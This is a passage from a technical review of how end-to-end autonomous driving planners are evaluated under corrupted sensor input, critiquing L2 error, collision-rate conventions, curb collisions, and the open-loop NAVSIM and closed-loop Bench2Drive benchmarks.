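Other language-based planners also take this shortcut of planning from the car's own motion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6, from the same family of models as LLaVA-Interleave. In closed loop it scored 91.3 out of 100 with images and written reasoning, and 92.9 with neither. They also tested a model based on Qwen2.5-VL that had images and reasoning. Its score fell only from 92.4 to 90.8 when they damaged the images with cropping and noise, and to 92.3 when they replaced them with images of a contradictory scene. Versions trained without past motion scored 87.9, and those trained without past motion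 or the car's current state scored 81.3.

*OpenDriveVLA* (2025) reports a similar pattern on nuScenes. Its smallest model had an L2 error of 0.39 metres without images. With images, the error was 0.75 metres whether the model lacked only the ego state or only the motion history.

A planner without language can be just as stable when it has the same kind of information. In Li and colleagues' tests, VAD with ego status in its planner kept its collision rate at 79% to 97% of the clean value in snow, fog, glare and rain. OpenEMMA's range in RoboDriveBench was 91% to 100%. A fair test of language would give both kinds of planner the same past motion and include a run with blank images, which RoboDriveBench lacks.

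In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's runs of Alpamayo R1, which come closest to a controlled test, writing out its reasoning did not make the model more robust to corrupted images.

Text can still affect the path. *GridDriver* (2026), which tests a planner that reasons in language before it plans, kept the images and the model fixed and changed only the text. Reversing a turn instruction moved the path towards the requested side, and changing the reasoning also moved the path. Some examples about clearance suggested that the text could outweigh the visual evidence. In fog, a correct warning in the text could therefore make the plan safer, and a mistaken "the road is clear" could make it worse.

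### Lidar and radar as pictures

RoboDriveVLM converts lidar and radar data into images, which its vision-language model can already process. It removes the ground points from the lidar data and draws the rest as a view from above, with height encoded in the colour channels. It draws the radar data as a second image, in which lines show how fast objects are moving. The model receives both images with the camera images and a text prompt, and outputs its waypoints as text.

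The best-controlled comparison in the paper is between the camera-only and full versions, which share the same underlying model and training method. In the most severe fog, the extra sensors cut L2 error from 0.75 to 0.44 metres and the collision rate from 0.39% to 0.21%, even though the lidar data were corrupted too. The radar data were not corrupted, which may have helped.

Darkness gave a very different result. At the hardest level, the full version had an L2 error of 0.91 metres and a collision rate of 0.46%, even though its lidar and radar data were intact. The camera-only version did no worse, at 0.89 metres and 0.45%. The model evidently couldn't use its working sensors to compensate when the images were almost black, much as BEVFusion couldn't use its cameras when the lidar failed.

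The averages in the tables hide this. At the two milder levels of darkness, the full version's collision rate was 0.14%, the same as on clean data. The average over all three levels is 0.25% only because the rate rose at the harshest level.

### Learning from the most confident sensor

The adapted version starts by planning three times from the same moment: once from lidar alone, once from the cameras alone and once from everything. Each plan is a string of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token as it writes. Liao and colleagues multiply these probabilities and pick the plan with the highest product:

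S* = the plan S with the largest Πᵢ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the plan's i-th token. Suppose a plan has only three tokens. If the lidar-only plan has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65. If the camera-only plan has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the product is 0.34. The lidar plan becomes the training target, so no human-driven path is needed. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make its plans from the other inputs more like the lidar plan.

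The team does this with 32 samples of the test data before each test, so the model does not adapt while it drives. It is also exposed to the corruption in advance, an advantage none of the other six systems had.

Under the most severe darkness, adaptation cut the collision rate from 0.46% to 0.32%, a difference of about eight frames, while L2 error fell only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88 metres. For the other five corruptions, the average collision rate fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, or one or two frames per run, and L2 error rose slightly.

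The method's main risk is that the most confident plan may be wrong. A model with almost no usable input from a sensor could still assign high confidence to driving straight ahead, and adaptation would then train it to produce the same plan from the sensors that still work. Liao and colleagues criticise earlier adaptation methods because a language model's confidence is inherently high and depends on the length of its output, but their own rule for choosing the target relies on the same confidence.

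### Garbled and incomplete prompts

Damaged prompts harmed some language-based planners more than any of the image corruptions did. Liao and colleagues inserted, deleted and reordered characters to simulate bit errors, and removed whole words to simulate lost data packets. Garbled characters raised DriveVLM's L2 error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres and doubled its collision rate to 0.59%, but hardly affected RoboDriveVLM. With missing words, DriveVLM's L2 error rose only to 0.80 metres, while RoboDriveVLM's rose from 0.39 to 1.35 metres and its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.63%. The camera-only version did worse, at 1.92 metres and 1.10%. When words were missing, adaptation halved RoboDriveVLM's L2 error to 0.67 metres, but its collision rate was still 0.47%. OpenEMMA's scores barely changed in either test. UniAD and VAD are not vulnerable to these corruptions because they have no written prompt.

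## Why trajectory error can stay low while collisions rise

Suppose a human driver passes a parked car with half a metre to spare. A model's plan for the same three seconds drifts steadily towards the parked car and ends 0.6 metres to the side of the human path. If the parked car is beside the last waypoint, the plan hits it. But the gaps between the two paths at half-second steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, so the L2 error, which is their average, is only 0.35 metres. All six planners that Fang and colleagues tested had larger errors on clean images.

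A second plan stays in the middle of the lane but brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while the human kept a steady speed. After t seconds it is t² metres behind the human's position, so the gaps at half-second intervals are 0.25, 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25 and 9 metres. Its L2 error is 3.8 metres, almost eleven times that of the first plan, but it hits nothing in front.

L2 error treats a metre sideways and a metre lengthwise as equally bad, but a car has far less room at its sides. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, while the gap to the vehicle ahead is often tens of metres. The formula also uses only the planned positions and the human driver's positions, so a parked car has no effect on the result.

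*Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting* (Khurana, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared five planners on nuScenes. At a three-second horizon, the planner trained purely to imitate had the lowest L2 error (2.47 metres) and the highest collision rate (1.95%). The paper's own planner, which was also penalised during training for leaving free space, had an error of 2.78 metres and a collision rate of 0.88%. Adding free-space forecasting to the imitation planner's training lowered both its error, to 2.30 metres, and its collision rate, to 1.29%, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

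Some hand-written planners show the same pattern. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested several of them on the objects and road areas that UniAD had detected. One type fixes the path first and then chooses only how far along it the car should be at each moment, so many of its errors are probably along the path. One version of this planner had a larger L2 error than UniAD's own planner (0.69 metres against 0.65) but less than half the collision rate (0.24% against 0.53%). The direction of the errors is only part of the explanation, since this planner also checks its speed against the forecast positions of other road users.

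### Rare errors and ordinary roads

A few very bad plans barely change an average over thousands. If 995 plans are each 0.60 metres from the human path and five are 4 metres away, the mean is 0.62 metres, only two centimetres higher than it would be without those five. If all five hit something, the collision rate is 0.5%, which is higher than most rates reported in the literature for clean sensor data.

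Corruption is likely to produce uneven errors like these. On an empty straight road, a planner with badly degraded sensor input will often plan the same path as one with clear input. The paths differ when the right one depends on an object or a bend that fog has hidden. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found some of the largest increases in Alpamayo R1's error when it was following a vehicle or approaching a stop signal.

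Turns are a small part of the test data. Li and colleagues report that 87% of the nuScenes evaluation samples carry the command to go straight. If a corruption added half a metre of L2 error to every turning plan and none to the rest, the average L2 error would rise by less than seven centimetres.

The collision rate is also an average, so it can hide differences between turns and straight driving. When Li and colleagues added a map-reading task to the training of their own simple planner, the L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and the overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. The collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but in straight driving it rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. A developer who looked only at the overall figures might have removed the map-reading task, even though it made turns safer.

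### CoIRL-AD in snow

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports the clearest published case of collisions rising under corruption with little change in trajectory error. In its snow test, CoIRL-AD's average L2 error rose by one centimetre, while its collision rate almost tripled.

| | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
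| L2 error, clean (m) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| L2 error, snow (m) | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Collision rate, clean (%) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Collision rate, snow (%) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

At one second the collision rate is already nearly six times its clean value, and a car executing the plan has little time to correct it.

A few badly wrong plans could explain these figures. Over about 6,000 frames, a 0.01-metre rise in mean error adds up to 60 metres. The rise in the collision rate corresponds to about 21 more colliding plans. If each of those plans were almost 3 metres further from the human path and every other plan were unchanged, the mean would rise by only 0.01 metres.

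A small sideways shift in many plans would also fit the figures. A few centimetres can turn a close pass into a collision, especially if the scoring rounds obstacles to a coarse grid. The two explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell from averages which is right.

For this planner, the corruptions also rank differently by L2 error than by collision rate. Excess brightness caused the largest L2 error of the five, 0.66 metres, but a collision rate of 0.26%, half the rate in snow. The two measures usually agree more than this. In RoboDriveBench, motion blur raised UniAD's collision rate ninefold and its L2 error by 79%.

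It is harder to say how much more dangerous snow made CoIRL-AD. The rates correspond to roughly 11 colliding plans on clean images and 32 in snow, and these plans aren't independent. The frames are half a second apart and each plan covers three seconds, so a single parked car can cause collisions in about six successive plans. Four such encounters could account for the whole increase.

### What counts as a collision

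The collision rate has serious faults of its own in an open-loop test, and some of them matter more when the sensors are degraded. It therefore does not fully make up for what L2 error leaves out.

Recorded traffic does not react, so if a planner brakes for a false object in the fog, the score may count a collision with the van recorded behind the car. Conversely, the score does not penalize a plan that would force another driver to brake hard, as long as the two vehicles' outlines never overlap.

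The common scoring code also assumes that the car never turns. When a car four metres long turns by 30 degrees, its front end is a metre to one side of where the code places it. In a bend, the code can therefore report a false collision on one side of the car and miss one that would happen on the other.

Coarse grids also produce false collisions. Zhai and colleagues scored the human driver's own path, which had hit nothing. The path still counted as a collision in about 2% of the validation samples when obstacles were rounded to half-metre squares, and in 3.0% with 0.6-metre squares. Published rates for planners are far below 2%, presumably because the scoring code skips moments when the human path already overlaps an obstacle. If so, it skips some of the moments when the car passes closest to obstacles, where a small error caused by fog would matter most.

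Papers then differ in how they turn overlaps into a rate. Consider a plan that clips a car at its fifth waypoint, 2.5 seconds ahead, and is clear again at the sixth. There are three rules in use:

| Rule | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap at exactly that moment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of waypoints so far that overlap | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.06 |
| Any overlap so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

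Under the three rules, the same plan therefore counts as zero collisions, about a twentieth of a collision, or a third of one. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) traces the first rule to UniAD's code and the second to the code of ST-P3 and VAD. Li and colleagues introduced the third because a car that has crashed at one waypoint can't continue to the next.

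Collision scores also differ in which obstacles they count. According to *ActiveAD* (2024), UniAD's scoring code includes only vehicles, while the code of ST-P3 and VAD also includes pedestrians. A plan that hits a pedestrian therefore counts as a collision under ST-P3's and VAD's code but not under UniAD's. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds pedestrians when it uses UniAD's reporting method.

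The set of plans evaluated also differs between papers. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 samples, but those near the end of a recording have less than three seconds of human driving left to compare with. Li and colleagues drop these samples, which leaves 5,119, while Zhai and colleagues count 4,819.

### One planner with three clean collision rates

These choices explain most of the disagreement over UniAD's collision rate on clean images, which is 0.62% in Li and colleagues' paper, 0.29% in Fang and colleagues' and 0.13% in *RoboDriveVLM*.

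The 0.62% comes from the strictest method, Li and colleagues' own, which counts any overlap.

The 0.29% almost certainly comes from UniAD's scoring rule. Fang and colleagues list L2 errors of 0.44, 0.88 and 1.51 metres at one, two and three seconds, an average of 0.94. Look's run of a released UniAD model gave nearly the same L2 error and collision rate under UniAD's rule, 0.95 metres and 0.28%. Look then scored the same model by Li and colleagues' method and got 0.65 metres and 0.53%, so the change of method alone nearly doubled the collision rate and cut the L2 error by almost a third.

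RoboDriveVLM's 0.13% collision rate is harder to trace because the paper does not name its collision code. Its L2 error of 0.66 metres for UniAD suggests that it averages over all waypoints up to each horizon. If it averages collisions the same way, we should expect a low rate, since most collisions happen late in the plan and the early waypoints bring the average down. The UniAD paper reports rates of 0.05%, 0.17% and 0.71% at one, two and three seconds. Linearly interpolating the half-second steps and averaging up to each horizon gives 0.13%. The exact match may be luck, but averaging alone could produce so low a figure.

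The choice of scoring can also reverse a comparison. Look's best planner on nuScenes samples many smooth paths around a reference line and picks the one it ranks best among those that hit nothing. It collides more often than UniAD's planner under UniAD's scoring (0.75% against 0.28%) but much less often under Li and colleagues' scoring (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of its collisions under UniAD's scoring come from two scenes in which the car is standing still and the coarse collision test puts its outline in the wrong place.

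No standard has emerged since. *ExploreVLA* (2026) reports an L2 error of 0.44 metres under one convention and 0.77 metres under the other. *PrismAD* (2026) calculates L2 error with VAD's method and collision rate with SparseDrive's.

### Leaving the road

A plan can also avoid every road user and still run off the road. Neither L2 error nor the usual collision rate penalises this directly, so Li and colleagues introduced the curb collision rate, the share of planned paths that cross a mapped road boundary. They draw the boundaries on a 0.1-metre grid and otherwise count crossings much as they count ordinary collisions.

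UniAD's last step adjusts the planned path to avoid occupied cells. In the paper's tests, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. Out of 5,119 plans, that is about six fewer collisions with road users and over 300 more with the edge of the road. The step receives no information about where the road ends. In one of the paper's examples, it steers away from the oncoming lane and into the road boundary.

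Even the small gain is in doubt, because the same step increased collisions in tests by Sun and colleagues. In the first second of the plan, the collision rate rose from 0.15% to 0.62%. Both teams accounted for the car's changing heading, and it is unclear why they got opposite results.

Curb collisions also show damage from corrupted images that the other scores do not. The table gives results for VAD with ego status in its planner, converted from Li and colleagues' percentages to numbers of plans out of 5,119. All figures are for the full three seconds.

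| Images | L2 error (m) | Plans that hit a road user | Plans that cross a road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 34 | 259 |
| Glare | 0.74 | 30 | 285 |
| Fog | 0.75 | 35 | 302 |
| Rain | 0.75 | 34 | 306 |
| Snow | 0.76 | 39 | 306 |
| Blank | 0.77 | 62 | 396 |

Fog and rain barely changed how often VAD's plans collided with road users, but each caused more than 40 additional plans to cross a road boundary.

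Fog raised VAD's L2 error by most of the amount that blank images did, but it caused only 43 extra road-boundary crossings, about a third of the 137 that blank images caused. The foggy images evidently still helped VAD find the road.

This measure is imperfect because some mapped boundaries are places where a car may drive, and the human path occasionally crosses them. The rate can also fall because a car that doesn't move can't leave the road. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to zero, its curb collision rate fell from 2.47% to 1.23%, although its plans were useless.

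Averages can mislead here as well. Li and colleagues blanked the cameras of a VAD model without ego status, and its overall curb collision rate stayed the same, at 3.8%. In turns the rate had nearly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.6%. On straight roads it had fallen from 3.1% to 1.7%, because the blinded model mostly planned to go straight ahead. (The column headings in the paper's table are the wrong way round. Only this reading agrees with the text and with the overall averages.)

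### The case for L2 error

Researchers still report L2 error despite these faults because, like any open-loop measure, it is easy to compute and repeatable. It also doesn't need labels for other road users.

L2 error also uses the data more efficiently, because every plan contributes a distance, whereas the collision rate often depends on a few dozen plans. If a corruption moves most paths by 20 centimetres, L2 error can show the change long before the number of collisions rises clearly above chance. The comparison is especially sensitive when the same model plans on the same frames with and without the corruption, because differences in scene difficulty cancel out.

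Within one family of models, L2 error and collisions often do move together. Khurana and colleagues trained one planner on increasing amounts of data from ONCE, another driving dataset, and scored it three seconds ahead:

| Training samples | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8.18 | 5.05 |
| 4,000 | 5.33 | 3.43 |
| 8,000 | 4.43 | 2.79 |
| 22,000 | 3.62 | 2.65 |
| 94,000 | 2.90 | 2.47 |

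L2 error was a good guide to which of these versions collided least, but it didn't reliably show how much safer each one was. Going from 8,000 to 94,000 samples cut the error by a third and the collision rate by only about a tenth.

The defence is much weaker for comparisons between different designs, since one planner may make mostly lengthwise errors and another mostly sideways ones. It also fails when a change makes a planner better at imitation but less cautious, or the reverse. Some methods of adapting a model while it drives lower L2 error but slightly raise collisions, so they would look like pure improvements if judged by L2 error alone. A low L2 error also does not guarantee a good closed-loop score.

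A sharp rise in L2 error under a corruption is therefore a reason to investigate what changed. But we learn very little about safety when the error stays flat, as it did for CoIRL-AD in snow.

### What an open-loop report should contain

Most of the remedies cost little, because they use plans that the researchers have already computed.

A report should give the number of colliding plans and the number of plans tested, as well as percentages. "11 of 6,019 rose to 32 of 6,019" is harder to misread than "the collision rate rose by 194%". The report should also name the scoring code, the rule for counting overlaps, the grid size and the types of road user included. Running the human driver's path through the same code would show how many collisions the code falsely reports.

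Each count needs a confidence interval. If colliding plans were independent, 11 of them would be compatible with a true expected number between about 6 and 20, and 32 with one between about 22 and 45. Even no collisions in 6,000 plans would be compatible with a true rate of 0.05%. But neighbouring plans often collide with the same object, so the intervals should be wider. A simple way to estimate them is to draw whole scenes at random from the test set, with repeats, recompute the rate, and do this a thousand times. This method would have shown that two scenes dominated the collisions of Look's planner under UniAD's scoring. The rate would have changed sharply whenever one of the two was left out or drawn more than once.

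Collisions are rare, so counting near misses can give more events to compare. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts a plan as positive if it comes within a metre of a road user. On clean data, between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans from UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive do so, which is hundreds of plans for each system. Many of these passes are harmless, since human drivers also pass parked cars at less than a metre, so the useful measure is how much the number rises when the images are corrupted.

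L2 error is more informative when split into its forward and sideways parts. The drifting plan at the start of this section would then have 0.35 metres of sideways error and no forward error, while the braking plan would have 3.8 metres of forward error and no sideways error. Evaluations should also report the tail of the error distribution, for example the error that only 1% of plans exceed and the number of plans more than half a metre off to the side. For CoIRL-AD, these two figures would help distinguish a few terrible plans from a slight drift in many.

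Evaluations should report all of this separately for at least straight driving and turns, and preferably also for following a vehicle and passing a stationary one. PrismAD already reports turns separately. The groups are small (13% of 5,119 plans is about 670), so the intervals matter even more for them.

Evaluations should report curb collisions alongside collisions with road users, so that readers can see when a planner reduces one by increasing the other. Every table of corruption results should also include a row for blank images, to show how much the planner used its cameras.

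## Closed-loop tests and what they add

In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plans it makes, so later plans can either compound an earlier error or correct it.

### How errors grow or shrink

Suppose mud on a lens makes a planner steer slightly too far left. It plans every half second, and each plan adds 0.1 metres of sideways error. What happens next depends on how the planner reacts to being off its line. A simple model is

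eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + b

where eₖ is the sideways error when the planner makes its k-th plan, b is the error that the fault adds each time, and a is the fraction of the old error that remains after the planner has reacted to it.

If the planner corrects half of the existing error each time (a = 0.5), the car settles 0.2 metres off its line. If it corrects nothing (a = 1), after ten plans, or five seconds, the car is a metre off and has crossed the edge of a typical lane. If its reaction makes the error worse (a = 1.2), the car is 2.6 metres off after the same ten plans. An open-loop test would give all three planners the same score, because it resets the error to zero before each plan and measures only b.

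Planners trained by imitation are prone to growing drift, and Guan and colleagues credit an earlier simulator benchmark, NoCrash, with making the problem explicit.

Degraded sensors can raise both numbers in the formula. Fog makes each plan less accurate, which raises b, and hides the lane markings the planner uses to detect drift, which raises a. A lasting fault such as mud is worse than random pixel noise of the same size, because mud shifts the car's path the same way every time, while errors from noise partly cancel. With a = 1 and an error of about 0.1 metres per plan, after ten plans the car would typically be 0.3 metres off if the errors were random, and a metre off if they all pointed the same way.

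Feedback can also correct an error in a single frame's plan before it causes a collision. Suppose spray blinds the cameras for one frame, and the resulting three-second plan drifts two metres to the left, into a parked car. An open-loop test would count this as a collision. A real car would follow that plan for only half a second, move about 0.3 metres to the left, and then plan again from a clear image.

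*VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same simulated episode do not match exactly, because variations in the graphics processor's calculations change the first plan by a few centimetres and the closed loop amplifies the difference.

### NAVSIM

NAVSIM sits between the two kinds of test. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, the planner receives sensor data from one recorded moment and plans a four-second path. A simulated controller then drives the car along this path through the replayed traffic. The planner gets no new images during the four seconds, so it can neither correct an error nor compound it. But the score depends on what happens to the car, not on its distance from the human path:

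NAVSIM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the car is standing still.
- **DAC (drivable-area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner estimates the car could safely cover.
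- **TTC (time to collision)** is 0 if, at any moment, the car is within a set time of hitting another vehicle at its current speed and heading. Otherwise it is 1.
- **C (comfort)** depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits.

Suppose fog hides a slow van until late. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress but gets too close to the van scores 1 × 1 × (5·0.8 + 5·0 + 2·1)/12 = 0.50, and a car that hits the van scores 0.

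Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100 and averaged over all scenes. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists the human drivers' average as 94.8. The drivers lose points almost entirely on progress, where they score 87.5.

The benchmark leaves out scenes that are too easy. On the unfiltered recordings, a baseline that holds speed and heading constant scores 79, compared with 91 for the human drivers. After filtering, the baseline scores 22 and the human drivers score 95. A planner that uses only the car's own motion therefore cannot do well on this benchmark, although it can on nuScenes.

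A second version of NAVSIM adds a limited test of recovery. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds each recorded scene as a 3D model and renders camera images from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner then plans again from these images. The second-stage score gives most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Yeon and colleagues used this version to test PriorEye with dirty lenses.

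Cao and colleagues used a closed-loop simulator to compare 83 planners. The two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, while a single-stage score explained 70%. But the planners received the true positions of all objects instead of sensor data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the score predicts driving with bad sensors. Cao and colleagues also removed scenes with water droplets or lens flare before building their 3D models.

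### Bench2Drive's Driving Score

Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, has 220 routes. Its main measure is the Driving Score:

Driving Score = (1/n) · Σᵢ RCᵢ · Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of routes, RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completes, and each infraction j on that route multiplies RCᵢ by a penalty pᵢⱼ. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the penalties, which include 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 42. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without any infraction.

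A planner's Driving Score depends on which of two protocols is used. One multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. The other, Bench2Drive's own, reports speed separately and allows more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the first and 73.9 under the second.

The routes are about 150 metres long, with one dangerous situation each. Short routes make it easier to trace a failure to its cause, but they give a slow drift less time to build up. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) also points out that models train in some of the towns where they are tested.

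*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found two faults in how the benchmark's software passes navigation instructions to the planner. The faults affected UniAD and VAD by very different amounts, so default scores are not strictly comparable between models.

### Which open-loop scores predict the Driving Score

Wang and colleagues collected published results to see which open-loop scores rank planners in the same order as the Driving Score. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

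Lower L2 error is better, so if it were a useful measure, its ρ would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven planners, but the seven pairs of values printed in the paper give −0.14. Both figures indicate a weak relationship.

For the NAVSIM score, ρ was 0.90 with eight planners. Progress alone reached 0.83, but the collision part alone only 0.45.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NC | EP | Driving Score |
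|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The L2 and NAVSIM comparisons use different planners and scoring protocols, so −0.36 and 0.90 can't be compared directly. UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both comparisons. The NAVSIM score ranks these three correctly, while L2 error reverses the order, with the lowest error (0.73 metres) for UniAD, which drives worst, and the highest (0.92 metres) for Hydra-NeXt, which drives best.

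All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions. Because these scores differ so little, the weak result for collisions doesn't mean that avoiding them is unimportant.

These correlations come from very small samples. By a standard approximation, a ρ of 0.90 from eight planners is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98, and a ρ of 0.45 with one from −0.4 to 0.9. The planners also differ in their sensors, image networks and training data. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same model's Driving Score varies by about five points between runs.

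### The role of slow driving

SafeDrive is the main exception to the pattern. It has the best collision score of the eight and the third-best NAVSIM score, but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which loses few points in four seconds but can lose many over a whole route. In their example, a slightly slow car misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time.

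This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't explain SafeDrive's results well. SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, yet both beat it on Bench2Drive. The Driving Scores in this comparison also come from the protocol that leaves out the penalty for slow driving. SafeDrive could still have lost points by running out of time or getting stuck in traffic, but the paper has no breakdown of infractions that would show whether it did.

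### NAVSIM scores with noisy images

All of these correlations come from clean sensor data. Fang and colleagues ran seven planners on NAVSIM with Gaussian noise at the highest of five severities. The "adapted" column shows the effect of their method, which adjusts a few of the planner's parameters using the noisy data.

| Planner | Clean | Noisy | Adapted | NC, clean → noisy | EP, clean → noisy |
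|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoalFlow | 91.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 98.4 → 97.9 | 85.2 → 83.7 |
| WoTE | 89.9 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 99.4 → 95.7 | 82.3 → 73.2 |
| MeanFuser | 89.0 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 98.3 → 92.1 | 83.3 → 72.9 |
| DriveLaW | 89.0 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 99.0 → 95.7 | 79.8 → 74.8 |
| LTF | 88.8 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 98.3 → 93.0 | 83.0 → 71.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.0 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 99.2 → 90.4 | 81.8 → 76.7 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 98.4 → 98.6 | 80.9 → 80.8 |

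The best and worst planners are only 4.3 points apart on clean images but almost 13 points apart with noise. The order also changes a lot, and the rank correlation (ρ) between the clean and noisy results is only 0.29. DriveVLA-W0, a vision-language-action model, goes from last to second. This probably isn't because it makes little use of its cameras, since planners without images do poorly on NAVSIM's filtered scenes.

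On NAVSIM, noise lowers DiffusionDrive's collision score from 99.2 to 90.4, which means it causes at-fault collisions in roughly one scene in eleven. In the same team's nuScenes test, noise at the same severity raises the planner's collision rate only from 0.08% to 0.29%. NAVSIM has harder scenes and longer plans, and the two tests use different versions of DiffusionDrive, so we can't attribute the difference to the scoring alone. But a planner that rarely collides under noise on nuScenes may collide often in more demanding traffic.

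Adaptation recovers between 0.2 and 0.8 points, or about 9% of the loss on average. The method can make only one adjustment per scene here, because NAVSIM requires only one plan for each.

### Bench2Drive results with noisy images

Fang and colleagues also ran five models in closed loop, on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive at the same noise severity. Each cell gives the Driving Score, then the percentage of routes with a collision.

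| Model | Clean | Noisy | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 / 20 | 68.6 / 40 | 74.2 / 30 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 / 20 | 40.6 / 80 | 45.3 / 80 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 / 30 | 50.0 / 70 | 59.3 / 40 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 / 50 | 38.7 / 70 | 43.7 / 70 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 / 60 | 52.1 / 70 | 56.0 / 60 |

SparseDriveV2 has the highest Driving Score in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but it loses half that score when the images are noisy. It collides on two routes with clean images and on eight with noisy ones. TCP-traj's score hardly changes, but it already collided on six of the ten routes with clean images. It rises from last place to second because other models' scores fall. The correlation between the clean and noisy rankings is ρ = 0.30, almost the same as on NAVSIM.

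Noise lowers these models' Driving Score by 28% on average, compared with a drop of about 10% in the NAVSIM score for the seven planners tested there. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because no model appears in both tests and the Driving Score cuts a route's result by 40% for a single collision with a vehicle. The larger drop is therefore consistent with compounding errors but doesn't establish them.

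Adaptation raises the Driving Score by 4 to 9 points. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation Wang and colleagues expect between runs on the full benchmark, and averages over ten routes probably vary more. Where Fang and colleagues had several versions of their method, they reported the one with the highest adapted Driving Score, which favours adaptation. TCP-traj scores higher with noise and adaptation than with clean images, which is more likely to be due to chance than to a full recovery.

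In one of the paper's individual cases, UniAD receives corrupted images and sideswipes a vehicle that cuts in front of it. After adaptation, it completes the route. Such cases illustrate a correction but don't establish how often corrections happen.

### Whether the correlation holds under corruption

Nobody has yet shown that a planner's NAVSIM score under sensor noise predicts its Bench2Drive Driving Score under sensor noise. Fang and colleagues' results can't be used to check this, because they ran no planner on both benchmarks.

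The relationship may change when sensors degrade. The collision part of the NAVSIM score barely varies between planners on clean images but ranges from 90.4 to 98.6 with noise, so it might predict closed-loop driving better with noise than without. But a four-second test from a single moment doesn't measure whether a planner corrects a drift or adds to it, which matters more when the fault lasts for the whole drive. Tao and colleagues' CARLA tests of VG-SAF used such lasting faults but had no matching open-loop test.

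A direct answer would require running the same planners on both benchmarks, with the same faults at the same severities. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) offers a useful design for the closed-loop tests. It pairs each altered CARLA route with a normal one that has the same location and traffic, so any difference in the result comes from the alteration or from chance. The alterations are unusual obstacles and behaviour, not sensor faults, and they reduced the success rates of seven models by an average of 22.8%. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

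### Rain in reconstructed streets

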